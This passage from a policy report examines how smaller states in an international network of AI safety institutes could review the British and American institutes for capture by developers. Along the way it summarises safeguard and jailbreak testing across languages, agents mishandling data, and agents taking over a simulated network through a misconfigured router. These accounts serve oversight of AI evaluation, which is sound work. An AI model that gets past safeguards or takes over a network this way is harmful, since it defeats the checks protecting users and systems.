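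The guidance's narrow scope is a bigger problem. It covers existing automated tests, mostly sets of questions that a computer can mark. It excludes tests of agents, attacks on safeguards, studies of whether a model helps people do dangerous things, and advice on how to build a test. "The Last Ones" falls outside the guidance for two reasons: it tests agents, and AISI built it. NAAIMES notes that many of the practices also apply to agents, and members plan to work on agents next. The guidance also excludes the interpretation of results, where an institute could most easily soften a finding.

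The Network's open questions would also make a review harder. Members have not agreed what evaluators should prioritise when time and money are limited, so a reviewer has no agreed basis for calling a missing test a failure. They also have not agreed whether every evaluation needs a risk model (an account of how the thing being measured could lead to real harm). The remaining questions are how much information to share, how flexible report templates should be, and how to test a whole AI system rather than the model inside it.

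None of the eight areas of consensus deals with conflicts of interest, so they are little use for a governance review. The Canadian institute's own paper, *What information should AI evaluators share?*, published by the industry ministry, ISED, recommends that evaluators disclose their relationship with the developer. It also separates what the public should see from what evaluators may share with trusted governments and oversight bodies. A review could borrow both ideas, though they are non-binding advice from one member.

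### Tests that an institute never ran

Critics could object that governance reviews, which may be the easiest kind for non-host states to carry out, are also the least demanding for an institute to pass. An institute might have exemplary contracts and strict rules on conflicts of interest but still favour a developer by choosing easy tasks, stopping too soon when trying to draw out a model's abilities, or never running the test most likely to embarrass the company. An auditor who cannot tell a hard task from an easy one would not notice this bias.

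Auditors and lawyers could not do the review alone. Rerunning the institute's tests would not be enough either, because it would repeat only the tests the institute chose to run. The best evidence of a test the institute left out is likely to be in its plans, budgets, minutes and emails. For example, if staff proposed a biological test in March and a manager cancelled it in April after a call with the developer, reviewers should find a record of it there.

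Outsiders can see very little of AISI's testing. Its early tests covered chemistry and biology, but none of the 2026 titles on the blog where AISI announces its work reports how a named frontier model performed in either field. Several report results for named models in cyber. AISI may have run chemistry and biology tests and told only ministers and developers because the details are dangerous, but outsiders can't tell whether it did. A reviewer with access to the files could quickly find out, and could confirm that the tests took place without publishing anything dangerous.

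Preregistration would make such a check much easier. In the version that NAAIMES describes, staff write down, review and approve their planned experiments before they start work with the model. A governance reviewer could then compare the plan with the final report and ask why each missing test was left out, and a technical colleague could judge the reasons. The colleague could also examine a few evaluations closely, including the token limits and the prompts that staff tried and abandoned. That would take one or two experienced evaluators rather than a whole testing team.

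Reviewers would still miss some omissions. If an institute's staff all came from the same few companies and shared the same assumptions, they might never have proposed an awkward test, so there would be no record of a decision to drop it. A reviewer could compare the institute's plans with those of other institutes, but those institutes may have overlooked the test too. She would then have to think of it herself, and whether she can depends on how well she knows the risks.

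## Finding reviewers with enough expertise

A reviewer who has run similar tests herself is much more likely to notice that an institute never ran an important one. Besides the United States and the United Kingdom, the Network's members with such experience are Japan, Singapore, South Korea, Canada, Australia, France, Kenya and the EU. Most of them do not appear to have published a current budget or headcount for their institutes.

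### What the eight institutes have

The clearest funding figures come from Australia. The government announced its institute in November 2025 and gave it A$29.9 million over four years, according to AAP's *AI on a budget*. Only A$3.5 million of that was for the financial year in which AAP reported. AAP put AISI's annual budget at A$120 million, about 16 times the Australian yearly average. *Supercharging our AI Safety Institute now could make all the difference* (2026), a page by the Australian MP Kate Chaney, gives the same ratio and summarises an argument that AISI got early access to models such as Anthropic's Mythos because of its generous funding. Funding can't be the whole reason, because CAISI has about an eighth of AISI's budget and also gets early access.

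The Australian institute is still being built. Planning documents that the Department of Industry, Science and Resources (2026) released under freedom-of-information law gave priority to hiring technical experts, who would begin assessing frontier models. By July 2026 a minister was calling the institute "a national testing capability" (Weatherall, 2026, *Australia's government has woken up to the risks of AI*). It works with frontier developers under memorandums of understanding (Department of Industry, Science and Resources, *AI safety science*), but a memorandum does not necessarily include early access to models.

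Most of the available figures for the other members are from 2024. *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024), by the Washington think tank CSIS, reported annual budgets of around $10 million for most members and 20 to 30 staff at the more established institutes. The table combines CSIS's figures with 2024 figures from Araujo and colleagues.

| Member | Money | Staff | Technical work since 2025 |
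|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | $37 million to set up its host centre in 2022; no recent figure | No recent figure | Led or co-led parts of two joint exercises; tested agents for data leaks |
| Japan | No recent figure | No recent figure | Co-led a test of ten languages; reran part of it |
| South Korea | No recent figure | No recent figure | Compared models of different sizes; tested agents with Singapore |
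| Canada | C$50 million pledged in 2024, period unspecified | No recent figure | Translated tasks and analysed transcripts |
| Australia | A$29.9 million over four years | No figure; recruiting | Ran cyber tests with outside experts |
| France | No recent figure | No recent figure | Supplied a benchmark of 13,000 cyber prompts |
| Kenya | No recent figure | No recent figure | Wrote ten fraud tasks with the tools to run them |
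| EU | €46.5 million to set up the AI Office | About 50 expected in its safety unit in 2024 | Ran cyber tests |

Singapore is the most experienced of the eight. Its institute wrote the Network's paper on how to test a whole AI system, according to the AI Security Institute. Singapore AISI and Korea AISI (2026) gave agents 12 routine tasks, such as employee onboarding, and looked for five kinds of data leak. Some agents completed the task but mishandled the data, according to a summary published with Singapore AISI's *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026).

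Singapore also brings in testers from other Asian countries. Its media and technology regulator recruited more than 80 people from 14 countries for a 2026 contest to extract private data from AI apps, and found that the apps performed inconsistently across languages (IMDA's *SG AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge 2026 Key Observations* (2026)). In an earlier contest, more than 350 people from nine countries got language models to produce over 1,000 stereotypes. The Frontier Model Forum, the industry's association, cites that result in *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026) as evidence of cultural blind spots. So Singapore has expertise that developers already find useful, although testing for stereotypes and data leaks is very different from testing for biological weapons risks.

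### The joint testing exercises

The Network has run three joint exercises, which are the best public evidence of what its smaller members can do.

In October and November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes led a pilot test of Llama-3.1 405B, an open-weight model from Meta. They tested it on school maths, on reading comprehension and in 14 languages. On the maths test, Singapore's first score was 89.9%, while the final British and American scores were 94.8% and 96.4%. The three teams shared code and logs to find out why, according to Singapore AISI's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024). They had used different limits on answer length and different ways of extracting the final answer from the model's text. After the fix, Singapore's score rose to 96.2%.

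The reading test is more relevant to capture. The American team scored the model at 82.7, Singapore at 77.5 and the UK at 73.3. The Americans had asked the model to reason step by step and had spent more time improving their prompts. The gap was more than nine points even though all three teams were competent and honest. An institute that wanted a model to look weak could get a similar gap by putting little effort into the test.

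In February 2025, Singapore and Japan led a test of safeguards in ten languages on two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2. Members translated more than 6,000 prompts about privacy, intellectual property, violent crime, non-violent crime and jailbreaking, and people at each institute checked the answers in languages they knew. Vij, Chua and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise*, found that safeguards in the other languages were usually slightly weaker than in English, but within about 10–15% of it. In Cantonese, Malay and Kiswahili, among others, the models sometimes gave a warning and then some of the harmful instructions anyway.

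The Australian and Japanese institutes also reran the Singaporean institute's tests in Mandarin and Japanese on slightly different computing set-ups, though they used models that anyone could download and had Singapore's full cooperation.

The UK led a separate cyber test on Mistral Large. It used the French benchmark and Cybench, a set of 40 hacking tasks, and gave the model ten attempts at each item. Japan and South Korea supplied translations, and several members, including the US, helped analyse the results, according to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2025).

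In July 2025, the third exercise tested agents, and the members presented the findings in Vancouver. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) later gave a full account. The US does not appear among the participants.

Singapore led the first half, on fraud and leaks of sensitive information. Members tested two agents on 156 tasks in each of nine languages. The larger agent ran on a closed model, whose parameters its developer keeps private, and behaved safely in about 33–57% of tasks, depending on the language. The smaller one ran on an open-weight model and behaved safely in about 14–35%. With 156 tasks, a score of 46% has a margin of error of about eight percentage points either way, so small differences between languages could be due to chance. Two other models also graded the agents' work. They disagreed with human graders in about 23% and 28% of cases,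 and were too lenient in most languages.

Singapore graded the agents' work on the English tasks. In a very small peer review, officials from Australia, Japan and South Korea then checked its grades against a shared guide.

The UK led the second half, on cybersecurity. AISI, the EU AI Office and Australia ran two open-weight models on Cybench and on InterCode, an easier set of 79 tasks. They varied the prompts, the tools, the temperature (how random the models' answers are) and the number of tokens. Most of these changes made little difference. Both models ran into faults in the test environment on 13–40% of the tasks they failed, which may have lowered their scores.

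A careful reader can find a mistake in the published results without access to the models. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise*, a summary of the work, reports that Model F got worse as temperature rose while Model E was largely unaffected. The main statistical analysis, by Seah and colleagues, shows the reverse. The mistake is harmless, but a reviewer should catch errors like this early.

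The exercises provide little evidence of how well the smaller members could test closed models. They included only two closed models, one as an agent and one as a grader, both in the third exercise and both anonymous. The members tested how the closed agent behaved when given harmful or risky tasks, which a paying customer could probably have done too. The published accounts describe no tests of unreleased models, no tests in which a developer switched off a model's safeguards, and no work on chemistry or biology. The exercises do show that staff from non-host states can build tasks, run agents, read transcripts and find each other's errors.

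### Learning on open-weight models

Staff who cannot get access to a closed model can learn a lot from an open-weight one. They can practise writing prompts, giving an agent tools, setting limits and reading transcripts for signs of cheating. They can also try to remove the model's safeguards without asking the developer. South Korea's institute tested six open-weight models for the third exercise, and France's ran a full set of tasks on a model it hosted itself.

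In July 2026, AISI found that two leading open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by four to seven months on cyber tasks. It drew no inference about other abilities, and the gap may differ in biology.

A gap of four to seven months would be serious for an institute that has to advise ministers before a model's release, but less so for a reviewer, who examines finished tests. If AISI tested a closed model in April and the review began in November, the reviewer might be able to practise on an open-weight model with similar cyber abilities. She could run a few tasks herself, see where the model got stuck, and ask whether AISI's staff had tried hard enough to get the closed model past the same point.

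But practice on weaker models can also mislead reviewers. In the third exercise, doubling the limit of 2.5 million tokens produced almost no extra successes, because one model gave up early and the other used the extra tokens unproductively. A reviewer who had worked on that exercise might conclude that 2.5 million tokens is plenty, although UK AISI acknowledges that testing at this limit understates what the latest models can do. UK AISI warned in its summary of the exercise that more capable models might need more tokens, but a reviewer who had only seen weaker models would have no basis for estimating how many more.

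Testing open-weight models is also poor preparation for testing the safeguards that a closed model's developer can run outside the model, such as filters and user monitoring. AISI's staff learn how those filters fail by attacking them, often with the developer's help. A tester in Nairobi can attack the public version of the same product, but she may lose her account for doing so.

### Deferring to people who know more

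Skilled reviewers may still hesitate to disagree with an institute that knows more than they do. The IMF had this problem before the 2007–08 financial crisis. Its economists regularly reviewed the policies of member states, including the United States and the United Kingdom, but failed to warn clearly of the crisis.

*IMF Performance in the Run-Up to the Financial and Economic Crisis* (2011), an investigation by the IMF's Independent Evaluation Office based on internal documents and interviews, found that staff were uncomfortable challenging the authorities of large advanced economies on monetary policy and regulation. Those authorities had better access to banking data, knew their own markets better, and employed large numbers of highly qualified economists. The evaluators thought this might be "intellectual capture". They noted that the IMF's views on the American financial sector had typically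 matched the Federal Reserve's, and that some staff doubted their managers would support them if they disagreed with a government.

The IMF's reviewers deferred even though they had doctorates, decades of practice and a permanent institution behind them. Officials from a new institute with a few dozen staff would have more reason to defer to AISI, which has tested more frontier models than they have and has seen the developers' confidential information.

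A reviewer of an AI safety institute has a narrower job than the IMF economists had, though. They had to judge whether a whole financial system was sound, and the officials they were questioning could always say that the data looked different from the inside. The reviewer does not need to know more about Mythos than AISI does to ask why a planned test is missing from the report. The evaluators also found that the IMF's staff deferred partly because they could not see the banking data, and better access to records would remove that cause.

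The IMF's staff also worked for an organisation in which the United States was the largest shareholder. A reviewer from Singapore answers to her own government, and she can return to a job that the institute under review does not control. She still faces some pressure, because her institute wants to keep working with AISI and CAISI, but less than the IMF's staff did.

The 2024 pilot exercise shows how deference might happen. When Singapore's maths score differed from the others, the three teams found a real error in the code, and Singapore was right to update its result. In a review, though, the smaller institute would probably always suspect its own work first. If it stopped looking for mistakes once its score matched AISI's, it would never find a mistake that AISI had made.

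One remedy is for reviewers to grade a sample of AISI's transcripts before they see AISI's grades. Seah and colleagues similarly kept the automated grades on a separate sheet to avoid influencing the human graders. Reviewers could then compare their grades with AISI's, and AISI would have to explain each disagreement. A reviewer who had already recorded a grade would also find it harder to change her mind just because AISI's staff sounded confident.

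### Where the reviewers could come from

None of the eight institutes is likely to have enough people to review AISI or CAISI on its own. Seah and colleagues list 70 contributors to the third exercise, but these include British staff and outside experts, and many of the 70 translated or graded tasks instead of running tests.

Pooling staff from several institutes is the simplest way to fill a team, because they have already worked together. In the third exercise, they divided the work by language and type of analysis, which saved time, but most results were examined by only one institute. The staff are also busy. If Australia's institute lent its two best testers for six months, it might have to stop much of its own work.

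Universities are a second source of reviewers. Australia's contribution to the third exercise came partly from the University of New South Wales' AI institute, alongside the national science agency's data research arm, a company called Mileva Security Labs and the non-profit Gradient Institute, according to the Department of Industry, Science and Resources. Academics have fewer diplomatic reasons to soften their criticism. But some depend on AI companies for funding, computing power or future jobs, and interviewees in the study by Wei and colleagues often named influence over academics as a route to capture. Few academics will have a security clearance or experience of testing models before release.

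Non-profit evaluators such as METR, an American organisation that tests frontier models, have the most relevant experience outside governments and companies. But they need developers' cooperation to gain that experience, so they may be as reluctant as AISI to publish a harsh finding. Many of their staff also work in the United States or the United Kingdom and share friends, former employers and assumptions with the institutes' staff. A team that relied on them would have good technical judgement, but its work might be hard to present as a review by other states.

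All three groups may have learned their methods from the institute they are reviewing. The Network's members designed its July 2026 guidance to complement a publication on benchmark tests from NIST, which houses CAISI. In the third exercise, the cyber testers used CAISI's version of Cybench and two AISI tools, the Inspect software and the HiBayES statistical framework.

Testers use Inspect to define tasks, connect a model to its tools, set limits, score results and log each step. This makes a review easier, because a reviewer who knows Inspect can open AISI's logs and follow what the model did. The members' review in February 2025 was shorter because they agreed at the start on Inspect and common prompts.

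But people who use the same software can make the same mistake. The teams found the maths error in 2024 because their set-ups differed and gave different scores. If all three had used the same faulty code to extract answers, their scores would have agreed and nobody would have looked for an error. Reviewers could miss an error in the same way if they reran AISI's tests in Inspect with AISI's own scoring code.

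Inspect is open source, so reviewers can at least read the code. They could also score a sample of the logs by hand or with a short program of their own, and run a few tasks in Moonshot, Singapore's testing toolkit. The pilot exercise used both toolkits, so the comparison is practical. Different software would not help with shared assumptions about which risks matter, so a team would also need some members from outside the evaluation community.

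The following sketch of a ten-person team is illustrative. It leaves out British and American officials, and it assumes the reviewers would read files and examine a few evaluations closely instead of rerunning every evaluation.

| People | Skill | Possible source | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Leading an inspection | Former head of a national audit office | No technical background |
| 2 | Auditing decisions and spending | Audit offices in Kenya and Canada | Cannot tell a hard test from an easy one |
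| 1 | Contracts and conflicts of interest | Competition authority in Japan | Unfamiliar with testing agreements |
| 2 | Running agent evaluations | Institutes in Singapore and South Korea | Partly trained on AISI's tools |
| 1 | Cybersecurity | EU AI Office or a private security company | The company may want work from developers |
| 1 | Chemistry and biology | Public laboratory or university | May never have tested an AI model |
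| 1 | Statistics | University | The university may take money from AI companies |
| 1 | Inside knowledge of frontier testing | Non-profit evaluator or former developer employee | Old loyalties |

The leader, the auditors, the lawyer and the statistician, who make up half of the team, would need no experience of AI testing. Most non-host states could supply people for these posts now. Agent testers, of whom the team would need two, are scarcer, but the joint exercises suggest that Singapore, South Korea, Australia and the EU each have some.

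The person with inside knowledge is the most awkward member because AISI's critics would doubt her independence, but she would know how developers and institutes really negotiate and which excuses are plausible. She could advise the others without voting on the findings. The team that reviewed the US aviation regulator after the 737 MAX crashes set a precedent for including insiders, since it had American experts on it.

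The post in chemistry and biology would probably be the hardest to fill. Many countries have good public-health laboratories, but a biologist who has never tested a model would struggle to judge whether a question is dangerous or whether the model's answer could be found in a textbook. She could practise on open-weight models for a few months if her government gave her a secure place to do it.

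## Getting access to models and records

Even a well-chosen team can review only what governments and developers let it see. For instance, a biologist who could use only the public version of a model would often be unable to tell whether the model lacked a dangerous ability or its safeguards were hiding it.

### Levels of access

The lowest level of access is ordinary use through a subscription, which gives a reviewer the finished product with its safeguards on. She can check whether it refuses the requests an institute reported it would refuse, and whether it handles harmless tasks as well as the institute found.

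Pre-deployment access lets the reviewer run the same checks while the developer still has time to fix a weakness. Under evaluation access, the developer also switches off some or all of the safeguards so that she can measure what the model can do. A few developers might go further and show her the model's parameters or training records.

A reviewer can read the institute's own records, such as test plans, logs and emails, without using the model.

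| Access | What a reviewer can check | What she still cannot see | Who can refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public product | Refusals and everyday performance | Abilities behind the safeguards | Developer |
| Restricted use, for example in cyber defence | Whether the model helps with that job | How it does on other tasks | Developer, host government |
| Pre-deployment access, safeguards on | How hard the safeguards are to get past | What the model could do without them | Developer, host government |
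| Evaluation access | The model's full abilities | How the institute reached its own result | Developer, host government |
| Institute's records | Choice of tests, abandoned runs, contact with the developer | Anything that nobody wrote down | The institute's government; developers, for confidential material |

A test that AISI published on 1 December 2026 shows how much depends on the level of access. AISI built Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong defences and no planted vulnerabilities, and told AI agents to take control of its research systems. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra succeeded in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol always failed, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). The models ran without their safeguards. OpenAI responded that AISI had tested a pre-release version and that the public one has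 tighter controls on risky cyber requests, according to the Turkish broadcaster TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*. A reviewer with a subscription could not repeat this test, because she would have only the public model. If it refused to attack the network, OpenAI's safeguards could explain the refusal, so she could not tell whether AISI's result was correct.

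Evaluation access would let her repeat the test, but she would still need AISI's records to answer some of the most useful questions. The agents succeeded in every "completed" run, so she would want to know how many runs did not finish, and why. She would also want the time and cost of every run. Help Net Security gives a median of 15.4 hours and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, while TRT Haber reported that the model solved the problem in 5 hours 18 minutes for $50. The lower figures presumably come from one fast run.

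AISI also admitted that a misconfigured router had let the agents disguise their traffic as coming from inside the network, so they could reach protected systems without first breaking into the outer machines. A reviewer who built her own network would probably not have repeated this mistake, and so would not have discovered it, but she could have found it in AISI's logs.

### Using a model for cyber defence

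Most of the access that non-host states gained in 2026 was for defending computer systems. It came through Project Glasswing, in which Anthropic gives selected organisations its Mythos models before wider release. Partners run the model on their own software, then review and repair the flaws it finds. By June, the first partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026).

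That number is good evidence that the model is useful, but it is not an evaluation, because nobody knows how many flaws the partners' software contained or what share of them the model found. An evaluator needs tasks with known answers, enough attempts to rule out luck, control over the settings, complete logs, and permission to publish. A company that uses the model to protect a power grid has no reason to negotiate for any of these.

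Lifting a model's safeguards does not by itself turn one kind of access into the other. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* explains that Mythos 5 is the same underlying model as Fable 5, which Anthropic sold to the public, but with certain safeguards lifted. A bank that has Mythos 5 therefore has a less restricted model than the public does, but it could still be using the model only to find flaws in its payment system.

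The bodies that received access were also mostly the wrong ones for a review. In Australia, the signals intelligence agency welcomed the news. In the EU, access went to ENISA, which deals with cybersecurity, rather than the AI Office, which belongs to the Network. Staff at these agencies could tell colleagues at the AI institutes what they had seen, if Anthropic's terms allowed it, but that would be a poor substitute for testing the model. Anthropic did list safety testers among the groups it wanted to prioritise later.

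### The access record of 2026

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in early April. Information Age reported that only the American and British governments and about 50 organisations, most of them American, had access at first. Anthropic briefed Australian agencies but did not let them use the model. AISI published its evaluation that month. Liz Kendall, then the British technology secretary, said on 28 April that many countries were "extremely interested" in learning from AISI, according to ARY News' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026). For most of them, the British government was then the best source of information about the model.

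On 2 June, Anthropic extended access to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries. Japan's finance minister, Satsuki Katayama, said her government and several Japanese banks were among them, and that Japan was "very grateful", according to Jiji Press' *Japanese Govt, Banks among 150 Entities Newly Given Mythos Access*. The other countries reportedly included France, South Korea, India and Germany. Canada, Singapore and Kenya, all members of the Network, were not named, though the list may have been incomplete.

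Ten days later, the US government imposed the export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. on a Friday and gave no details of the security concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Business Standard's *Howard Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* reported that Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, required a licence before any "foreign person" anywhere could use the models, and threatened criminal and civil penalties. His letter made no exception for AISI, even though AISI had helped test Fable's safeguards before launch.

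American organisations got access back first. By 27 June, the US government had allowed more than 100 of them to use Mythos 5, according to The Business Times' *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos AI to 'trusted' US organizations* (2026). The government lifted the controls on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them.

The EU waited much longer. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026) reported on 1 June that ENISA would join Project Glasswing. A month later, the European Commission said the invitation had not yet led to "effective access" following the export ban, according to MLex's *EU to 'intensify' Anthropic discussions over Claude Mythos access* (2026). Thirty members of the European Parliament had written to the Commission in May to demand access for ENISA. Anthropic declined an invitation to a parliamentary hearing, citing short notice.

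On 10 September, the Commission confirmed that ENISA was testing Mythos 5, five months after Anthropic announced the first Mythos model. ENISA was also testing GPT-6 Astra, which it received within about a week of the model's release, according to The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra*. The EU gained new legal powers over such models in August, but the Commission has not said whether these affected ENISA's access. OpenAI's speed suggests that access depends a lot on the company. Neither the Commission nor Anthropic disclosed which configuration of Mythos 5 ENISA had, so it is unclear whether this was evaluation access.

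Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 on 1 September for American organisations only. For the first time, the UK's AISI did not test an Anthropic model before its release, according to *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (Kelly, 2026). AISI's director told a parliamentary committee that nobody outside the United States had the model, which suggests that Anthropic had not singled out AISI. But Anthropic gave AISI no explanation, NDTV Profit reported.

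On 24 September, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from AISI until US agencies had reviewed them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). An American official said the aim was to secure US systems before partners saw the models, and that this was the policy for every new frontier model.

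The Telegraph reported on 11 October that the White House had dropped the request. Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the interruption at 17 days, the time between the two news reports. It may have been longer, since the White House must have made the request before Politico heard of it. The reversal means that American developers can give AISI early access without going against the government, according to The Business Times' *US reverses course on request that AI developers not share models*. It does not oblige anyone to share anything.

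When Bloomberg asked whether the arrangement would last, Kanishka Narayan, the British AI minister, said that anyone who relies on another country's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". The arrangement seems to have held so far, at least with OpenAI, which gave AISI the pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra that it tested on Zero Energy.

### A host government can cut off its reviewers

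CAISI belongs to the same government that imposed the June controls and made the September request. If Singapore and Australia were reviewing CAISI, that government could cut off their access to the models they needed halfway through. It might not need a legal order, since Anthropic appears to have complied with the September measure, which was only a request.

The United States could also disrupt a review of AISI, because Britain controls AISI's files but not OpenAI's or Anthropic's models. A Canadian team could repeat one of AISI's tests on GPT-6 Astra only if the British government shared the tasks and the American government did not object to the model being shared.

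The June order also applied to foreign nationals inside the United States, so flying the reviewers to Washington would not solve the problem. Under a similar order, an Australian official in CAISI's office would need a licence to query the model.

Nothing suggests that the US government has ever used access to punish a critic. In September it cited security concerns, and Anthropic's account of the June order also suggests a security concern. Both interruptions were short, and a six-month review could still be completed after losing a model for two or three weeks. But Lutnick did not explain in his letter why the restrictions were necessary. If a similar letter arrived the day after reviewers had sent CAISI a critical draft, they could not tell whether the timing was a coincidence.

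A review agreement could reduce this risk. The host government could license named reviewers before they start, and the developer could promise to keep the tested version available until they finish. The government could still revoke a licence, so reviewers should start with the tests that need a closed model and read files later. Files they had already copied would be much harder to take away, although an institute might refuse to let copies leave its building. Access to open-weight models is safer still, because reviewers can keep using a model once they have downloaded it.

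### Agreements between developers and non-host institutes

Australia and Japan have no frontier developers, but their institutes have dealt with the companies directly. Australia's has memorandums of understanding with them. Anthropic signed a memorandum of cooperation with Japan's institute in October 2025, when the company opened an office in Tokyo, and the two planned to work together on evaluation methods.

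To be useful in a review, an agreement would have to specify the version of the model, whether the safeguards will be off, and who keeps the logs, all of which a general memorandum can leave out. Most importantly, it would have to let the institute use its access to check another institute's work. A developer that lets Japan test a model to protect Japanese banks may not want Japan to use the same model to show that CAISI was too lenient.

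Australia also has an indirect route, through AISI. The two countries' institutes signed an agreement in 2026 to share information and exchange staff, according to ITPro's *UK and Australia agree to work more closely on AI security*. An Australian tester who spent a year at AISI could learn how it elicits a model's abilities and what its transcripts look like, which would be hard to learn in Canberra. But she would be working under AISI's confidentiality rules and might be reluctant to criticise recent colleagues, so she would be better placed to review CAISI than AISI.

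Developers could offer more access if governments agreed on it. One of the four "guardrails" that Andy Burnham proposed on 30 November is that independent experts should be able to check how developers manage risks, according to 10 Downing Street's *Prime Minister Andy Burnham*. But an international agreement on checking developers would not automatically give reviewers access to a government institute's files.

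### What AISI and CAISI could share with the Network

*Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* (Thurnherr, 2025) contains the most detailed proposal for sharing. Thurnherr asks what the two institutes would themselves benefit from giving the Network, which makes her conclusions more realistic than a list of what other members would like.

She argues first that sharing helps members agree on risks and standards. Developers would then face fewer conflicting demands and have less reason to move to the country with the weakest rules. Sharing would also build trust, since other states may hold the two governments responsible for preventing harm from models built in their jurisdictions. Finally, it would let more institutes contribute to research that AISI and its American counterpart are too small to do alone.

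The main argument against sharing is that developers might stop cooperating if an institute passed on their secrets. Leaks, even of test methods, could also help a rival state or a criminal. Thurnherr adds that too much sharing could leave every institute using the same methods.

She then asks whether each kind of information is sensitive or proprietary, and whether leaking it could speed up the development of more capable AI or threaten national security. If both answers are no, the institutes should share the information by default. If an answer is unclear, they should decide case by case. If either answer is yes, they should hold the information back for now, although they might still share it with a single trusted ally.

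| Thurnherr's tier | Examples | Use in a review |
|---|---|---|
| Share by default | Lessons from running an institute, evaluation standards, testing software, definitions of an AI incident | Criteria and tools |
| Decide case by case | Detailed test methods, early research, risk forecasts, results shared after a model's release | Most of a methods review |
| Hold back by default | Results before release, pre-deployment access, developers' proprietary information, cyber incidents at developers | Repeating tests on an unreleased model |

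Reviewers could get test results more easily by waiting until a model is released. Thurnherr puts these results in the most restricted tier before release but in the middle tier afterwards. Reviewers would lose very little by waiting, since they are checking whether the institute did its job properly and do not have to advise a minister on the release.

Her tiers leave out the records that matter most for detecting capture: an institute's contracts with developers, its emails with them and the changes developers asked for in draft reports. These would not help anyone build a more capable model, and most would be of little use to a hacker. They may contain commercial secrets, but an institute could often black those out. By her two questions, many of these records would belong in the first or second tier. An institute would probably be more reluctant to hand them over than their tier suggests,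 because they could embarrass it.

Thurnherr warns that her proposal depends on conditions that may change. If Parliament gave AISI the power to demand models, for example, keeping developers' trust would matter less and AISI could share more.

### How Britain and Norway practised inspecting a warhead

Arms control inspectors have a similar problem with secrets, and Norway, which has no nuclear weapons, has helped to work on it. In 2007, Norway and the United Kingdom began studying how inspectors could confirm that a state had dismantled a nuclear warhead without learning how to build one. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids the United Kingdom to help other states build nuclear weapons and forbids Norway to seek such help. VERTIC, a London non-profit that specialises in verifying treaties, took part as an independent observer.

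One half of the UK–Norway Initiative was a device called an information barrier. A detector measures the gamma rays from a closed container. The full measurement could reveal secrets about a warhead inside, so electronics in the device check it against criteria both sides have agreed, such as the presence of weapons-grade plutonium. The device then shows a green or red light, and nobody sees the measurement itself.

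Both sides have to trust the device. The host fears it might secretly record the measurement, and the inspectors fear the host might have rigged it to show green every time. British and Norwegian scientists therefore designed it together and kept it simple. One way to guard against rigging is to build several identical copies, then let the inspectors pick one at random for the measurement and another to take apart.

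The other half was managed access, the rules for letting inspectors into a secret site. In June 2009, the two countries held an exercise in Norway with their real roles reversed. The Norwegians played a nuclear-armed state called Torland, and the British played inspectors from a state without nuclear weapons. The "warhead" contained radioactive cobalt instead of plutonium. The inspectors followed it through a mock dismantlement under escort, using seals, tags and radiation measurements to check that nobody had swapped or removed anything. The Norwegians were the inspectors in a second exercise, held in Britain in December 2010.

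Britain reported to the treaty's 2010 review conference that states with and without nuclear weapons could work together on this without spreading dangerous knowledge. The exercises left one large problem unsolved. Inspectors could follow a sealed container from room to room, but they could not be sure that the host had put a real warhead in it.

Norway was able to contribute despite having no nuclear weapons because it had research reactors, radiation specialists and a government willing to pay for years of work. That is encouraging for Singapore or South Korea, which have experienced testers but no frontier developer. It is less encouraging for a state whose institute has barely started. Britain also wanted the project to succeed, whereas an institute suspected of capture may not want its reviewers to succeed.

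### Managed access to AI tests

Supervised work on site would be the easiest part to copy. A reviewer could read transcripts on AISI's computers in its office, with a member of staff beside her. She would choose the transcripts at random, so that AISI could not show her only its best work. Before she left, AISI could check her notes for dangerous details, such as a working jailbreak, but it should not be able to remove criticism. The same arrangement would work for emails and contracts. It would be harder in the United States, because CAISI does some of its testing in classified environments and there is a risk of another export order.

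Remote queries would suit reviewers who could not travel or get a licence. A reviewer would send her own task to the institute, which would run it on the model and return only the score, so she would never see the model's dangerous answers. But she would be relying on the institute to run the task honestly, which is what she is supposed to be checking. She could also ask the institute to run some tasks on an open-weight model, and run the same tasks on that model herself. If the institute's scores were far from hers, she would have a reason to doubt its other scores.

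Reviewers could use an information barrier to check a few narrow facts about records without reading them. Suppose AISI reports that a model succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts. A small program, written jointly and run on AISI's computers, could count the attempts in the logs and show green if there were exactly ten. AISI could have deleted an unwanted attempt before the count, so the program should also compare the logs with the developer's record of how much AISI used the model. AISI would have to explain any mismatch, though the cause could be innocent, such as practice attempts by staff.

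Computer files also offer a partial answer to the problem of the missing warhead. A developer can calculate a digital fingerprint of a model's parameters, a short string of characters that changes if anyone alters the file. If it gave AISI the fingerprint during the original test, reviewers could later check that they had the same model without seeing the parameters. But someone the reviewers trusted would have to watch the developer calculate it, or the developer could supply the fingerprint of one model and run another. The fingerprint would not cover the filters and instructions around the model, so AISI would have to record those separately.

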